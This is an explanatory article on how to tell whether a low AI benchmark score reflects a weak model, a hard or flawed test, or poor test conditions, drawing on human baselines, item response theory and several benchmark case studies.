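# Weak model or hard test? Reading low benchmark scores with human baselines

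## What can a low benchmark score mean?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers give to artificial intelligence (AI) systems to measure and compare their abilities. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write computer code or work through tasks with many steps. A low score often means that the model is weak, but it can also come from the problems themselves or from how someone ran the test. Readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

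### Items, keys and scores

Each question, puzzle or task in a benchmark is called an item. Its answer key is either a stored answer or, for programming tasks, a set of automatic tests that the submitted code must pass. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems, to illustrate the three parts of any benchmark: a phenomenon the designers want to study (here, multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task that stands in for it (short answers to word problems) and a metric that turns responses into numbers (whether the response matches the stored answer exactly). The paper reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and finds that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring. Exact matching takes little effort, but a correct answer in an unexpected form scores zero.

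A benchmark score is usually the proportion of items that the model got right. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from NIST, the US government's standards agency, distinguishes between two quantities the score can represent. It can be the model's accuracy on these particular items or its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The second is less certain because the benchmark contains only a sample of those questions.

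A score should also be compared with the chance level, which is what a test taker would get by guessing. The chance level is 25% when each question offers four options and 20% when it offers five, as *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) records for three common tests. When questions call for written answers, it is usually close to zero. On a four-option test of 100 questions, a model that can answer 20 and guesses at the other 80 can expect to score 20 + 80/4 = 40, so half of its score comes from guessing. If the same test required written answers, a score of 40 would usually mean that the model could answer about 40 of the questions.

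*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) compares model scores with both chance and expert accuracy. The test had four-option questions in 57 subjects. Most models of the time scored near chance. The largest version of GPT-3 beat chance by almost 20 percentage points on average, which was real progress, but it was still well short of expert accuracy in every subject.

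### Four causes of a failed item

When the scoring program marks a model's answer wrong, the simplest explanation is that the model lacks the ability the item tests. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) give an example that any adult can check. Someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea because "it" got full of ink. Asked whether "it" was the pen or the coffee, most of the models they tested in January 2025 chose wrongly, although the question is sound.

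An item can also be sound but so hard that nearly everyone fails it. An item is sound if a test taker can solve it from the material provided and its key accepts correct solutions. The designers of Humanity's Last Exam tried to collect 2,500 such questions at the edge of expert knowledge. One asks for a translation of ancient Palmyrene script from a tombstone. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) explains that the designers threw out any question that a leading model could already answer. This selection made low scores almost certain. When the exam appeared in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its stronger o1 scored 8%.

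A third possibility is that the item is impossible, ambiguous or wrongly marked. Vendrow and colleagues found a word problem in which ten cattle stalls become twenty halfway through, and a question about a curve that omits the curve's equations. Another problem states that there are 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags there are, but the stored answer was 2. A model that correctly answers 14 loses the point, and greater ability would not have helped it.

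Lastly, the test conditions can lower a model's score. The model may have too few steps to finish, or it may fail to put a correct answer into the required format. Psychologists have long distinguished competence (what a subject is able to do) from performance (what it does on a given test). Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, recalls Jean Piaget's observation that infants under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth. Piaget concluded that they do not know the toy still exists. Later researchers argued that the infants may know this but forget to search, or be unable to coordinate the movements. Mitchell's group found a similar gap when models had to infer a rule from pictures of coloured grids. Some models stated the intended rule correctly but produced the wrong grid because they misjudged its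 dimensions from the image.

The causes can combine, even within one item. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) describes a physics question on which GPT-5.2 did much better once the researchers replaced the word "comoving" with "attached", so the wording had caused some of the errors. But the model still got the reworded question right only 80% of the time, so other errors had a different cause.

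A model can lack an ability even when the item that tests it is extremely hard. If a model has a fair chance at the Palmyrene inscription and cannot translate it, it lacks the ability to translate it, as almost all people do. Since the model can be weak and the item hard at the same time, asking which is true is less useful than asking what the failure shows about how the model compares with people, or with the best possible solver, who would get every sound item right.

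### One score, two opposite conclusions

Suppose a model scores 40 on a test of 100 items with written answers, so guessing plays no part. The table below shows two possible breakdowns of its 60 failures by cause. Each failure counts once, and an item that nearly everyone fails goes in the second row even though the model also lacks the ability.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Model lacks an ability that most people have | 48 | 5 |
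| Item is sound, but nearly everyone fails it | 4 | 25 |
| Item is flawed | 3 | 20 |
| Test conditions got in the way | 5 | 10 |
| **Total failures** | **60** | **60** |

To compare the model with people, we assume that a group of competent people, unhampered by the test conditions, solves every item except the flawed ones and the ones that nearly everyone fails.

In case A, the model is weak and the test is mostly fine. People score 93, and the attainable maximum, the highest score that correct work can earn given the test's flawed items, is 97. Better test conditions would raise the model's score from 40 to 45, still 48 points below the human score.

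In case B, people score only 55, and the highest possible score is 80. With better conditions the model would reach 50, five points behind people, so it would be a mistake to read its score of 40 as a sign of a large gap between them. The model would still fail 30 sound items that the best possible solver would get right, but people fail 25 of those 30 too.

The developer in case A should work on the model. In case B, the first job is to repair the test, because the score is a poor guide until then.

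### What human results add

For a real benchmark, nobody can see the table of causes, but one way to recover part of it is to give the same items to people. This produces a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on a benchmark's items. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) ask that people work under the same conditions as the system, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The basic reason for collecting a baseline, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, is that it helps to show whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. Many benchmarks lack a human baseline. Only 32.4% of the articles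 that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their results with one.

In the invented example, the overall human scores, 93 and 55, are enough to tell the cases apart. Results for each item give more information. For *StateSight* (2026), for example, a benchmark of spatial puzzles for models that read images, thirty adults attempted the same 60 items as the models. The researchers sorted the items by how many people and how many of two models solved them. This let them identify the items that at least 80% of people solved and both models failed.

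The simplest version of this sorting has one group of people, one model and four possible outcomes. The last two columns give the number of items in each case of the invented example.

| Outcome | What it suggests | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | The item is solvable and within reach of both | 40 | 40 |
| Only people pass | The item is probably sound; the model lacks the ability, or the test conditions hampered it | 53 | 15 |
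| Only the model passes | The item is probably sound; people lacked the knowledge, time or care, or the model had met the answer in training | 0 | 0 |
| Both fail | The item is very hard or flawed | 7 | 45 |

The second row matters most when a model scores low. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of whether models understand data from industrial machines, treats a human solution as the strongest evidence that an item is solvable. A robotics expert answered 60 of the items, and the same grading program marked the expert's answers and the models' answers. A human success of this kind is strong evidence that the item and its answer key are sound, but it doesn't show that the test conditions were. In case A, the model would have solved five of the 53 items under a better set-up, and the human results don't show which five.

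The human result is harder to interpret when people and models both fail an item, because the item could be very hard or flawed. Of the seven such items in case A, four are very hard and three are flawed, but they look alike in the table. On one question in the physics test mentioned above, students and all three models did poorly. The students' wrong answers were spread over several options, while the models tended to choose a single one. The two groups may therefore have gone wrong for different reasons, but this doesn't establish whether the question was fair.

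Real data seldom contain zeros like those in the third row of the example. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), the human baseline and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 82% on 500 questions about collections of documents, but on 107 of those questions one was right and the other wrong. Because their totals were so similar, each must have correctly answered roughly 50 questions that the other missed. People failed 86 questions in all, and most of the models reliably solved 24 of these, so a question that people fail is not necessarily defective. It is also common for people to solve questions that models miss. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared people with two models on eight datasets, and in every dataset people correctly answered some questions that both models missed.

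### Who needs to know the cause

Developers use benchmark results to decide what to work on next. OpenAI warns in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that flawed tests can distort research priorities. Earlier in 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, it asked whether the remaining failures on that popular programming benchmark came from the models or the dataset. Training a model against flawed items wastes a team's time at best, and at worst teaches the model to reproduce mistakes in the answer key.

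Each cause of a low score implies a different forecast for later scores. If a test has many flawed items, scores will level off below 100% however good the models become, which can look like a slowdown in AI progress. If the test conditions caused the low score, changing the settings can raise it immediately. Whatever the cause, a low score is weak evidence that progress will be slow. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, scores rose during 2026 from below 1% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* to 99.9% in its later report on GPT-6 Astra.

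The stakes are probably highest for people who set safety thresholds. A developer may promise stronger safeguards once a model can give real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and then use a low score on a relevant test to argue that the model is still below that threshold. If the score was low because the prompt was badly chosen, the argument fails, and a model that needs stronger safeguards may go without them. This is why the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to work on elicitation, the search for prompts and settings that bring out what a model can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological safety tests, asks developers to report how many people took the test for comparison, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. It asks developers with no human baseline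 to explain why and offer another point of reference.

Flawed items can also make a threshold unreachable through correct answers. If a safety policy called for new safeguards at a score of 85 on the test in case B, a model that answered every item correctly would not trigger them, because it would score only 80.

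## Can difficulty be measured apart from who takes the test?

In case B of the invented example, the model failed 25 sound items that nearly everyone fails. Calling those items hard describes the people who tried them as much as the items themselves. A stronger group might solve all 25, and the same failures would then count as evidence that the model is weak. A measure of difficulty that depended only on the item would avoid this problem.

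### What "intrinsically hard" can mean

An item may be impossible to answer as written, like the question about a curve whose equations are missing, no matter who takes the test. A careful reader can sometimes tell this without testing anyone.

An item can also require many steps or a lot of computation from any solver. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of an exercise made of ten simple additions that earns credit only if all ten answers are right. A solver who gets each addition right 80% of the time, with independent errors, will get all ten right only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. They call this amalgamation and warn that it makes test takers look less able than they are. Anyone can count the steps in advance, but the failure rate also depends on how reliably the solver does each step, and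 a spreadsheet would do ten thousand additions without an error.

Often, though, "intrinsically hard" means only that every group tested so far has failed, and that can quickly stop being true. On ARC-AGI-3, the label "too hard for models" would have been accurate for only a few months.

### The share who answer correctly

The classical measure of an item's difficulty is the share of a population that answers it correctly. If 30 out of 100 students solve an item, its value is 0.30, and a lower value means a harder item. The measure is easy to compute, but it depends on which students take the test.

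*From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026), a study of university programming exams, reports on two groups of students in an introductory computing course in autumn 2021. The groups took exams with largely the same items, which an AI model rated as about equally difficult overall, but the mean pass rate was 0.690 on one exam and 0.377 on the other. The study attributes the gap mainly to differences between the students, although the unshared items may account for some of it. A reader who saw only the lower pass rate would have thought the exam much harder than it was for the other group.

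### A formula for ability and difficulty

Item response theory tries to deal with this by estimating the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the items together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, apply the common two-parameter version to language models. Apart from a constant that only changes the units of *a*, their formula for the chance of a correct answer is:

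P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the test taker's ability.
- *b* is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. A test taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.
- *a* is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance rises as ability passes *b*. With a = 1, a test taker one unit above the item's difficulty has a 73% chance and one unit below it a 27% chance. With a = 3 the figures are 95% and 5%.
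- exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Suppose a test taker with θ = 0 takes a test on which every item has a = 1 and b = 2. The chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + exp(2)) = 1/8.39, or about 12%. Now suppose a weaker test taker, with θ = −1, takes an easier test, with b = 1. The difference θ − b is still −2, so the chance is still about 12%. A score of 12 out of 100 fits both cases equally well.

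More data of the same kind would not help. Adding a constant *k* to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted chances, since (θ + k) − (b + k) = θ − b. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every *a* gives the same predictions. Takayama and Shimizu therefore have to fix the zero point and the unit by convention, for instance by giving a reference group an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

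The data can determine the distance in ability between test takers who answer the same items. If one model scores 27% on items with a = 1 and another scores 12%, the first is one unit more able, regardless of where the scale's zero is set.

### People as the anchor

Suppose a group of people takes the same test as the model, and the researchers set the group's ability at 0. They can then calculate the items' difficulty from the group's score, and the model's ability from that difficulty and the model's own score. In each row below, the model scores 12% and a = 1.

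| People's score | Difficulty of the items, b | Model's ability, θ | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2 | 0 | Hard items; the model equals the people |
| 27% | 1 | −1 | Fairly hard items; the model is somewhat weaker |
| 88% | −2 | −4 | Easy items; the model is much weaker |

The zero point of the scale is still a convention. "Weak" here means weaker than this group of people, and the model would place lower if it were compared with a group of specialists.

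People do not have to take the whole benchmark to be compared with models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that separate sets of results can share a scale if they have some items or some test takers in common. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) used shared items in *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 problems. They gave 246 people 20 randomly chosen problems each, with five hours to work and any tools they liked, including AI. They then analysed the human results together with those of 52 model set-ups, using a version of the two-parameter model that allows partial credit. The average participant scored 0.13 on the resulting scale, near the middle of the models, and the best 15 scored 1.73, above every model working alone.

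Patel and colleagues treat the human results as a pilot. The figure for the best 15 probably overstates their ability, since choosing people by their scores on 20 problems favours those who were lucky with the problems they got. Because participants could use AI, the results do not show where people without it would fall on the scale.

Any such link requires items to have the same difficulty and discrimination for people as for models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls this property measurement invariance and treats it as necessary for comparing the two populations. Suppose people score 73% and a model 27% on one half of a test, while both score 27% on the other half. With discrimination a = 1, the first half puts the model's ability two units below people's, and the second half puts it level with theirs. No single gap in ability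 fits both halves, and the total score depends on how many items of each kind the designers included. Researchers can check for invariance by estimating the item parameters separately for people and for models and testing whether they differ.

Models and people must also answer and be scored under the same rules. Takayama and Shimizu had two sets of results for the same 22 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. One set recorded whether each answer was right, and the other recorded the probability that the model gave to the right option. The models tended to come out as more able on the right-or-wrong results. Much of the shift seems to come from the scoring. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.6 earns a full point when only its top choice counts, but 0.6 when the score is the probability itself. If a change of scoring can shift a model's measured ability,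 it can also distort a comparison between models and people.

Each item also needs both right and wrong answers from the anchor group. If everyone fails an item, the formula's best estimate of the item's difficulty is infinite, so the results show only that the item is too hard for that group.

### Difficulties fitted from models alone

Much recent work on AI benchmarks uses no human results and treats the models as the population of test takers. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) chose 12 models of very different strength, with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They ran each model 4 to 32 times on every item of 21 benchmarks and recorded how often it succeeded. They then fitted a one-parameter version of the formula, in which items differ in difficulty but all have the same discrimination.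 For four more benchmarks, which test models as agents, they used published results.

Sun and colleagues argue that measuring an item's difficulty requires knowing how capable the failing models are, as well as how often they fail. If models with ability θ = −1 solve one item 27% of the time, and models with θ = 1 solve another 27% of the time, the second item is two units harder. This correction matters most when different models try different items. When every model tries every item equally often and there is no guessing, the one-parameter formula ranks the items in the same order as their failure rates and changes only the spacing between them. The fitted scale is more useful for adding new items. Sun and colleagues wrote new versions of existing questions, ran the same models on them, held the models' abilities fixed and estimated only the new difficulties.

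To test how much the results depended on the choice of models, the researchers left out one model at a time and fitted the difficulties again. On every benchmark, the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.972 with the originals, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The lowest correlation for any single refit was 0.914, on a set of logic puzzles. So no single model determines the scale. But high agreement is partly to be expected, because each refit still uses 11 of the original 12 models, and the check does not show what would happen with a different kind of test taker.

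In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ordered six models from weakest to strongest and looked for the point at which each item became solvable. They then repeated this with two other sets of six models. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, this point came later on average with two of the sets than with the third. Some items had no such point. On PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, 61.93% of the items showed no overall gain in accuracy from the weaker to the stronger models in one set.

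Takayama and Shimizu found a similar problem in a much larger collection of about 6,500 model entries. For 121 of the 270 high-school mathematics items in MMLU, the fitted discrimination was zero, so more capable models were no more likely to answer correctly. Such an item has no usable difficulty value. It may be too hard for nearly all the models, or its answer key may be wrong, and the fit does not show which.

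One extension of the formula adds a ceiling, the highest chance of success that even a very able model could have on an item. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this ceiling feasibility and estimates it for 41,871 items from the results of 12 models. A low estimate shows only that the strongest of the 12 models did badly on an item. A stronger model might do better, so the estimate doesn't establish that the item is flawed rather than merely hard, which is the distinction the ceiling is meant to capture. The difficulty estimates were also less stable when the researchers changed the set of items. Difficulties fitted to random subsets of 30%, 50% and 70% of the items correlated with the full results at 0.90, 0.74 and 0.95.

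The number of models limits precision too. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the item estimates shrank with the square root of the number of test takers, so halving the error takes four times as many test takers. Running the same model again does not add a test taker, and models built from one another may add less than the same number of unrelated models would.

Even a very precise scale of this kind describes only what is hard for models. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted difficulties for six datasets, using results from more than 4,000 models for each. They sorted the items into ten groups by difficulty and tested newer models not used in the fit. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest, so the order carried over to new models. But the order had little relation to most of the human-based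 measures they tried, such as school grade. Some of those measures, including question length, are poor guides to what people find hard, so a comparison with human solve rates would be more informative. *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematics questions, compared difficulties fitted from one family of models with human difficulty ratings and found a rank correlation of only 0.28.

If no model in the set can tell the time from a picture of a clock, the fit will give the clock questions very high difficulties, even though most adults could answer them. When all the models share a weakness, their low scores can therefore make the test look hard, and distinguishing a weakness from a hard test requires results from other test takers.

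### Scales built from whole-benchmark scores

Item-level results are often unavailable, so some researchers use total scores instead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses the same curve with a model's capability in place of θ and a whole benchmark's difficulty in place of *b*. The researchers fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but the benchmarks have enough models in common that the method can compare two models that never took the same test.

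The zero point is as arbitrary here as it is for single items. Ho and colleagues set it by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65. Because the anchor is a benchmark, the scale measures how far apart the models are but not how they compare with people. The researchers link it to people only indirectly, by relating capability to how long tasks take people.

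Total scores also don't show which items a model failed. If a quarter of a benchmark's items have wrong answer keys, a model that answers everything correctly scores 75%. In a formula whose maximum is 100% (with a slope of 1), that score puts the model only 1.1 units above the benchmark's difficulty. Item-level results would at least show that the strongest models keep failing the same quarter. Ho and colleagues also think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where few models have yet done well. Near 0% the curve is almost flat, so a large change in difficulty barely changes the predicted score.

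### Rating what an item demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues object that item response parameters depend strongly on the systems and benchmarks in the sample. They instead rate each item from its text, using 18 rubrics they wrote for different kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field. Each rubric runs from level 0 to level 5 and above. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items. A story that tests whether the reader can follow someone's false belief might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. One rubric rates volume, so ten simple additions rate higher on it than a single addition, but the same on quantitative reasoning.

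The researchers then estimate a model's ability on each scale from how its success rate falls as items demand higher levels, without comparing it to other models. If a model's ability in some skill is 2 and an item demands level 4, they predict failure and can name the weak skill. The ratings predicted success on individual items well, including items from benchmarks that the prediction method had not seen.

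Of these methods, this one comes closest to measuring difficulty independently of who takes the test. But a level describes what an item requires, and we need results from actual test takers to know how often they fail at that level. The ratings also assume that the item is sound, since a wrong answer key doesn't change what the question requires and so wouldn't affect its rating.

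## What follows when people solve the items a model fails?

People are the natural choice for those other test takers. But a model can fail an item that people solve because of the test conditions, as happened on five of the 53 such items in case A. Researchers therefore need an argument for concluding that the model lacks an ability that people have.

### The argument, premise by premise

Four premises together rule out a very hard item, a flawed item and poor test conditions as the cause of the model's failure.

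| Premise | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| 1. People and the model got the same items, with the same answer key. | The model's items were harder, or more often flawed, than the people's |
| 2. People reached the keyed answer by solving the item and not by guessing. | The item is flawed, or nearly everyone fails it |
| 3. People had no advantage in information or practice. | The model failed because it had less to work with |
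| 4. The format and settings did not block the model. | The model failed because of some other test condition, such as a limit on its steps |

If all four hold, the remaining explanation is that the model lacked an ability these people have. How many people must solve the item depends on the claim. A couple of genuine solutions are enough to show that the item is sound, but most people must solve it before anyone can say that the model lacks an ability most people have.

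*SlackBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on collaborative software projects, has a human baseline of 84.5%, from three researchers who had no part in building the benchmark. They worked in the same environment as the agents but were free to use AI tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their success is good evidence that the tasks are sound but poor evidence that people have an ability the models lack, because a model may have done some of the work.

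The argument also assumes that the model's failure was not a slip. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 elementary prompts, started from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Even models that usually succeed can fail often enough to meet that criterion. If every model had an independent 90% chance of success on each try, a question would still have a 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% chance of producing an error in 20 tries. The best five of the 18 models later tested got 96% to 98% right on single tries, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed on every repeated run of four related prompts. These models mostly have the abilities in question but use them unreliably, so researchers should run a model several times before concluding that it lacks an ability.

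### Solving or guessing

Suppose ten people try a four-option question and two of them choose the keyed answer. If all ten had guessed, the chance of at least two hits would be:

1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 10 × 0.25 × 0.75⁹ ≈ 1 − 0.056 − 0.188 ≈ 0.76

Here 0.75¹⁰ is the chance that nobody picks the keyed answer, and the last term is the chance that exactly one person does. Ten people guessing average 2.5 correct answers, so two correct answers are no evidence that anyone solved the question. Six or more would be evidence, since ten guessers get that many only about 2% of the time. But on a 100-question test, guessing alone would produce about two such questions, so anyone searching a long test for solvable items needs a higher threshold.

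Lucky guesses are rarer when people have to write an answer than when they choose from a list. If a blind guess has a 1 in 100 chance of matching the key, which is an overestimate for most questions that call for a number or a phrase, the chance that at least two of ten guessers match it is about 0.4%. So if two people out of ten independently write the keyed answer, they almost certainly worked it out from the item. Two people who conferred, or who asked the same chatbot, provide only one piece of evidence because their answers aren't independent.

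People's answers can match the key without showing that the item is sound in two cases. First, some questions call for a written answer but have only two plausible ones, and if ten people guessed between them at random, at least two would match the key about 99% of the time. Second, people can match a wrong key by making the same common mistake as its author.

Luck can inflate a human baseline even when people did solve the task. On ARC-AGI-3, the score depends on how few actions a player needs, and the original baseline for each level was the second-best human result. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a level where players had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice could rule out the lowest action count however well they played afterwards. The second-best result on such a level probably came from someone who happened to choose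 well.

### Why averages are not enough

The argument is about specific items that people solve and the model fails. Two average scores do not show whether such items exist. For example, people and a model could both score 50% on two 100-item tests, solving the same items on one test and different items on the other.

| Outcome | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 50 | 0 |
| Only people pass | 0 | 50 |
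| Only the model passes | 0 | 50 |
| Both fail | 50 | 0 |
| **People's score** | **50%** | **50%** |
| **Model's score** | **50%** | **50%** |

On test X, the model solves exactly the items that people solve, so no item supports the argument. On test Y, people solve 50 items that the model fails, and these support the argument, but the model solves the other 50, which people fail. The model and people have equal average scores on both tests, so the averages alone don't show this difference.

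A gap between averages can mislead as well. If the model failed 20 items on test X that people solved and 50 that people also failed, its score would be 30%, but only the 20 could point to an ability that it lacks and people have. The other 50 would account for most of its failures without showing how it differs from people.

### Fair terms for both sides

Premise 3 is probably the hardest to establish, because people bring a lifetime of experience to any test. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) recommend that researchers comparing people with an algorithm list the abilities a task draws on besides the one under study, such as memory, attention and reading, and design the task so that these give neither an unfair advantage. They also recommend giving both the same items, or at least items matched in type and difficulty.

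The human baseline should also meet the standards of a psychology experiment. Cowley and colleagues recommend a small trial run to check that people understand the task, a random order of items, attention checks, and participants from outside the research team. The report should state how many people took part, how expert they were and how much their results varied. Cowley and colleagues mention one claim that a program had surpassed people at classifying images, which was based on a comparison with a single human annotator. For chemical and biological safety tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state how they recruited participants and how the human test differed from the model's.

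Cowley and colleagues applied their advice in a study of learning from one example. Participants saw five examples from each of five classes of object, followed by a single example of a new class. They then sorted further images into the six classes. The researchers used computer-generated shapes that resembled nothing familiar, because people would have had years of practice with real objects that the algorithm lacked. They labelled the known classes with letters to avoid giving verbal clues, and kept blurred reminders of the classes on view so that the task would not test memory for pictures. The analysis included 134 people, with 50 responses to each trial.

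| Trials | People | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, five examples of the class | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| Easy, one example | 95.8% | 54.4% |
| Hard, five examples | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| Hard, one example | 70.4% | 36.7% |

With five examples, the algorithm roughly matched people on the easy trials and beat them on the hard ones. With one example, its score fell by about 40 points, while people's scores barely fell. The shapes were unfamiliar, so past experience is unlikely to explain the difference. The control was imperfect, because participants were told to use the blurred images only as reminders, but some may have compared the test image with them directly.

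Whether people's experience gives them an unfair advantage over a model depends on the claim being tested. Prior experience would spoil a test of learning from one example. But if the claim is that a model understands everyday scenes less well than people do, everyday experience is part of what the test is meant to measure. In both cases, it would be unfair to let only one side practice on the test's own puzzles or to give one side clearer instructions.

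### StateSight: five items out of 60

*StateSight* uses three kinds of spatial puzzle: finding which face of a folded cube is opposite a marked one, counting the blocks in a tower when some are hidden, and counting the separate regions in a pattern of grey squares. A program draws each puzzle and computes its answer, so errors in the answer key are unlikely. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each attempted 300 puzzles of each kind. The thirty adults each attempted 20 of each kind. They had no time limit but could not use calculators, AI, web searches or scratch drawings.

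On the cubes, people averaged 80.8%, GPT-5.5 59.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 53.3%. On the towers, the averages were 68.8%, 33.3% and 18.7%, and on the grids they were 64.3%, 28.3% and 7.3%. The human averages cover 20 items of each kind and the model averages cover 300, so the researchers treat the gaps as descriptive only. The results on the 60 shared items are more informative.

| | Both models failed | One model solved it | Both models solved it | Total |
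|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for people (at least 80% solved it) | 5 | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| Hard for people (under 70% solved it) | 16 | 4 | 2 | 22 |

The other 19 items fell between the two thresholds. Only five of the 60 items were easy for people and too hard for both models. At least 24 of the 30 people solved each of those five, which guessing cannot explain. Even on a cube puzzle, where only five faces could be opposite the marked one, the chance of at least 24 of 30 people guessing correctly is far below one in a billion.

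The 16 items in the second row are harder to interpret. "Hard" means that fewer than 70% of people solved the item, so one that 18 of the 30 people solved would count as hard. If 18 people independently reached the same count, that would still be excellent evidence that the puzzle was sound. Models that failed such an item would have done worse than many of the participants, but not worse than nearly all of them.

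Premise 4 is doubtful even for the five easy items, because the models might solve some of them with reasoning on and sharper images. The researchers switched off both models' extended reasoning, capped responses at 128 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and set GPT-5.5's image detail to low. People could take as long as they liked and zoom in on the pictures. No correct answer was lost to formatting, since every model response had the required form.

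### Humanity's Sixth Sense: a large gap with better checks

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the companies Scale AI and Elorian, is a much larger test. It has 522 questions about images and videos that any attentive adult should be able to answer. One asks whether a diver can see a particular fish, which is behind the diver. Twenty people scored 93.1%, and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. By late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the top score on Scale AI's leaderboard site, Scale Labs, with 55.4%. Both model scores have a margin of error of about four points, so Gemini's lead over GPT-6 Astra may be due to chance, but its score is still almost 38 points below the human score.

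People and models answered the same 522 questions in their own words. The human results amount to one answer per question, of which 486 (93.1%) were correct. One answer is weak evidence about any single item, but three reviewers in turn also had to approve each question and its answer, and only 522 of 3,466 drafts survived. This review makes flawed items less likely, but it also raises the human score by removing questions that people disagreed about. The 93.1% is therefore a poor measure of how often people agree on everyday scenes in general.

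Guo and colleagues checked for guessing by running GPT-6 Astra again without the images and videos. It scored 6.6% and answered only four questions correctly on all three attempts. Most of its lucky answers were to questions with two plausible options, such as whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. People said they were unsure of 63 of their answers, but 85.7% of those were right, so they were seldom guessing even when unsure.

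The questions require no specialist knowledge, so people don't have that advantage over the model. The authors are more cautious about questions on what someone in a picture feels or intends. They treat those results as a measure of agreement with the annotators, because people in other cultures may read the same face differently.

The test conditions account for some of the gap. GPT-6 Astra received each video as a series of still frames. It answered 33.8% of the video questions correctly with 10 frames, 45.3% with 100 and 51.7% with 500, the number used for the main result. On 388 of the tasks, the researchers also ran four models inside software that let them crop, enlarge and re-examine the material over many steps. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 54.4% to 59.3%. Across all four models, failures fell from 944 to 759.

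When the models could inspect the evidence more closely, the number of failures that had looked like missing abilities fell by a net of about a fifth. Most remained, and even the best model with these tools scored far below humans. Of the two benchmarks, this one gives stronger evidence that models lacked something people have.

### Which ability is missing

Most items need several abilities, so a failure does not show which one the model lacks. In the one-example study, Cowley and colleagues attribute the algorithm's failure to its poor handling of unequal numbers of examples, rather than to an inability to recognise a new kind of object. The algorithm labelled each image by looking for the most similar stored examples, and classes with five examples easily outvote a class with one.

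One remedy is to test the steps of a task separately. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of research methods with an essential detail missing or unclear. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 9.6% at finding the defect in real cases. When told the defect, it scored 80.6% at proposing a useful way to resolve it. A single test of the whole task would have recorded a failure without showing that the model struggled mostly with finding the defect.

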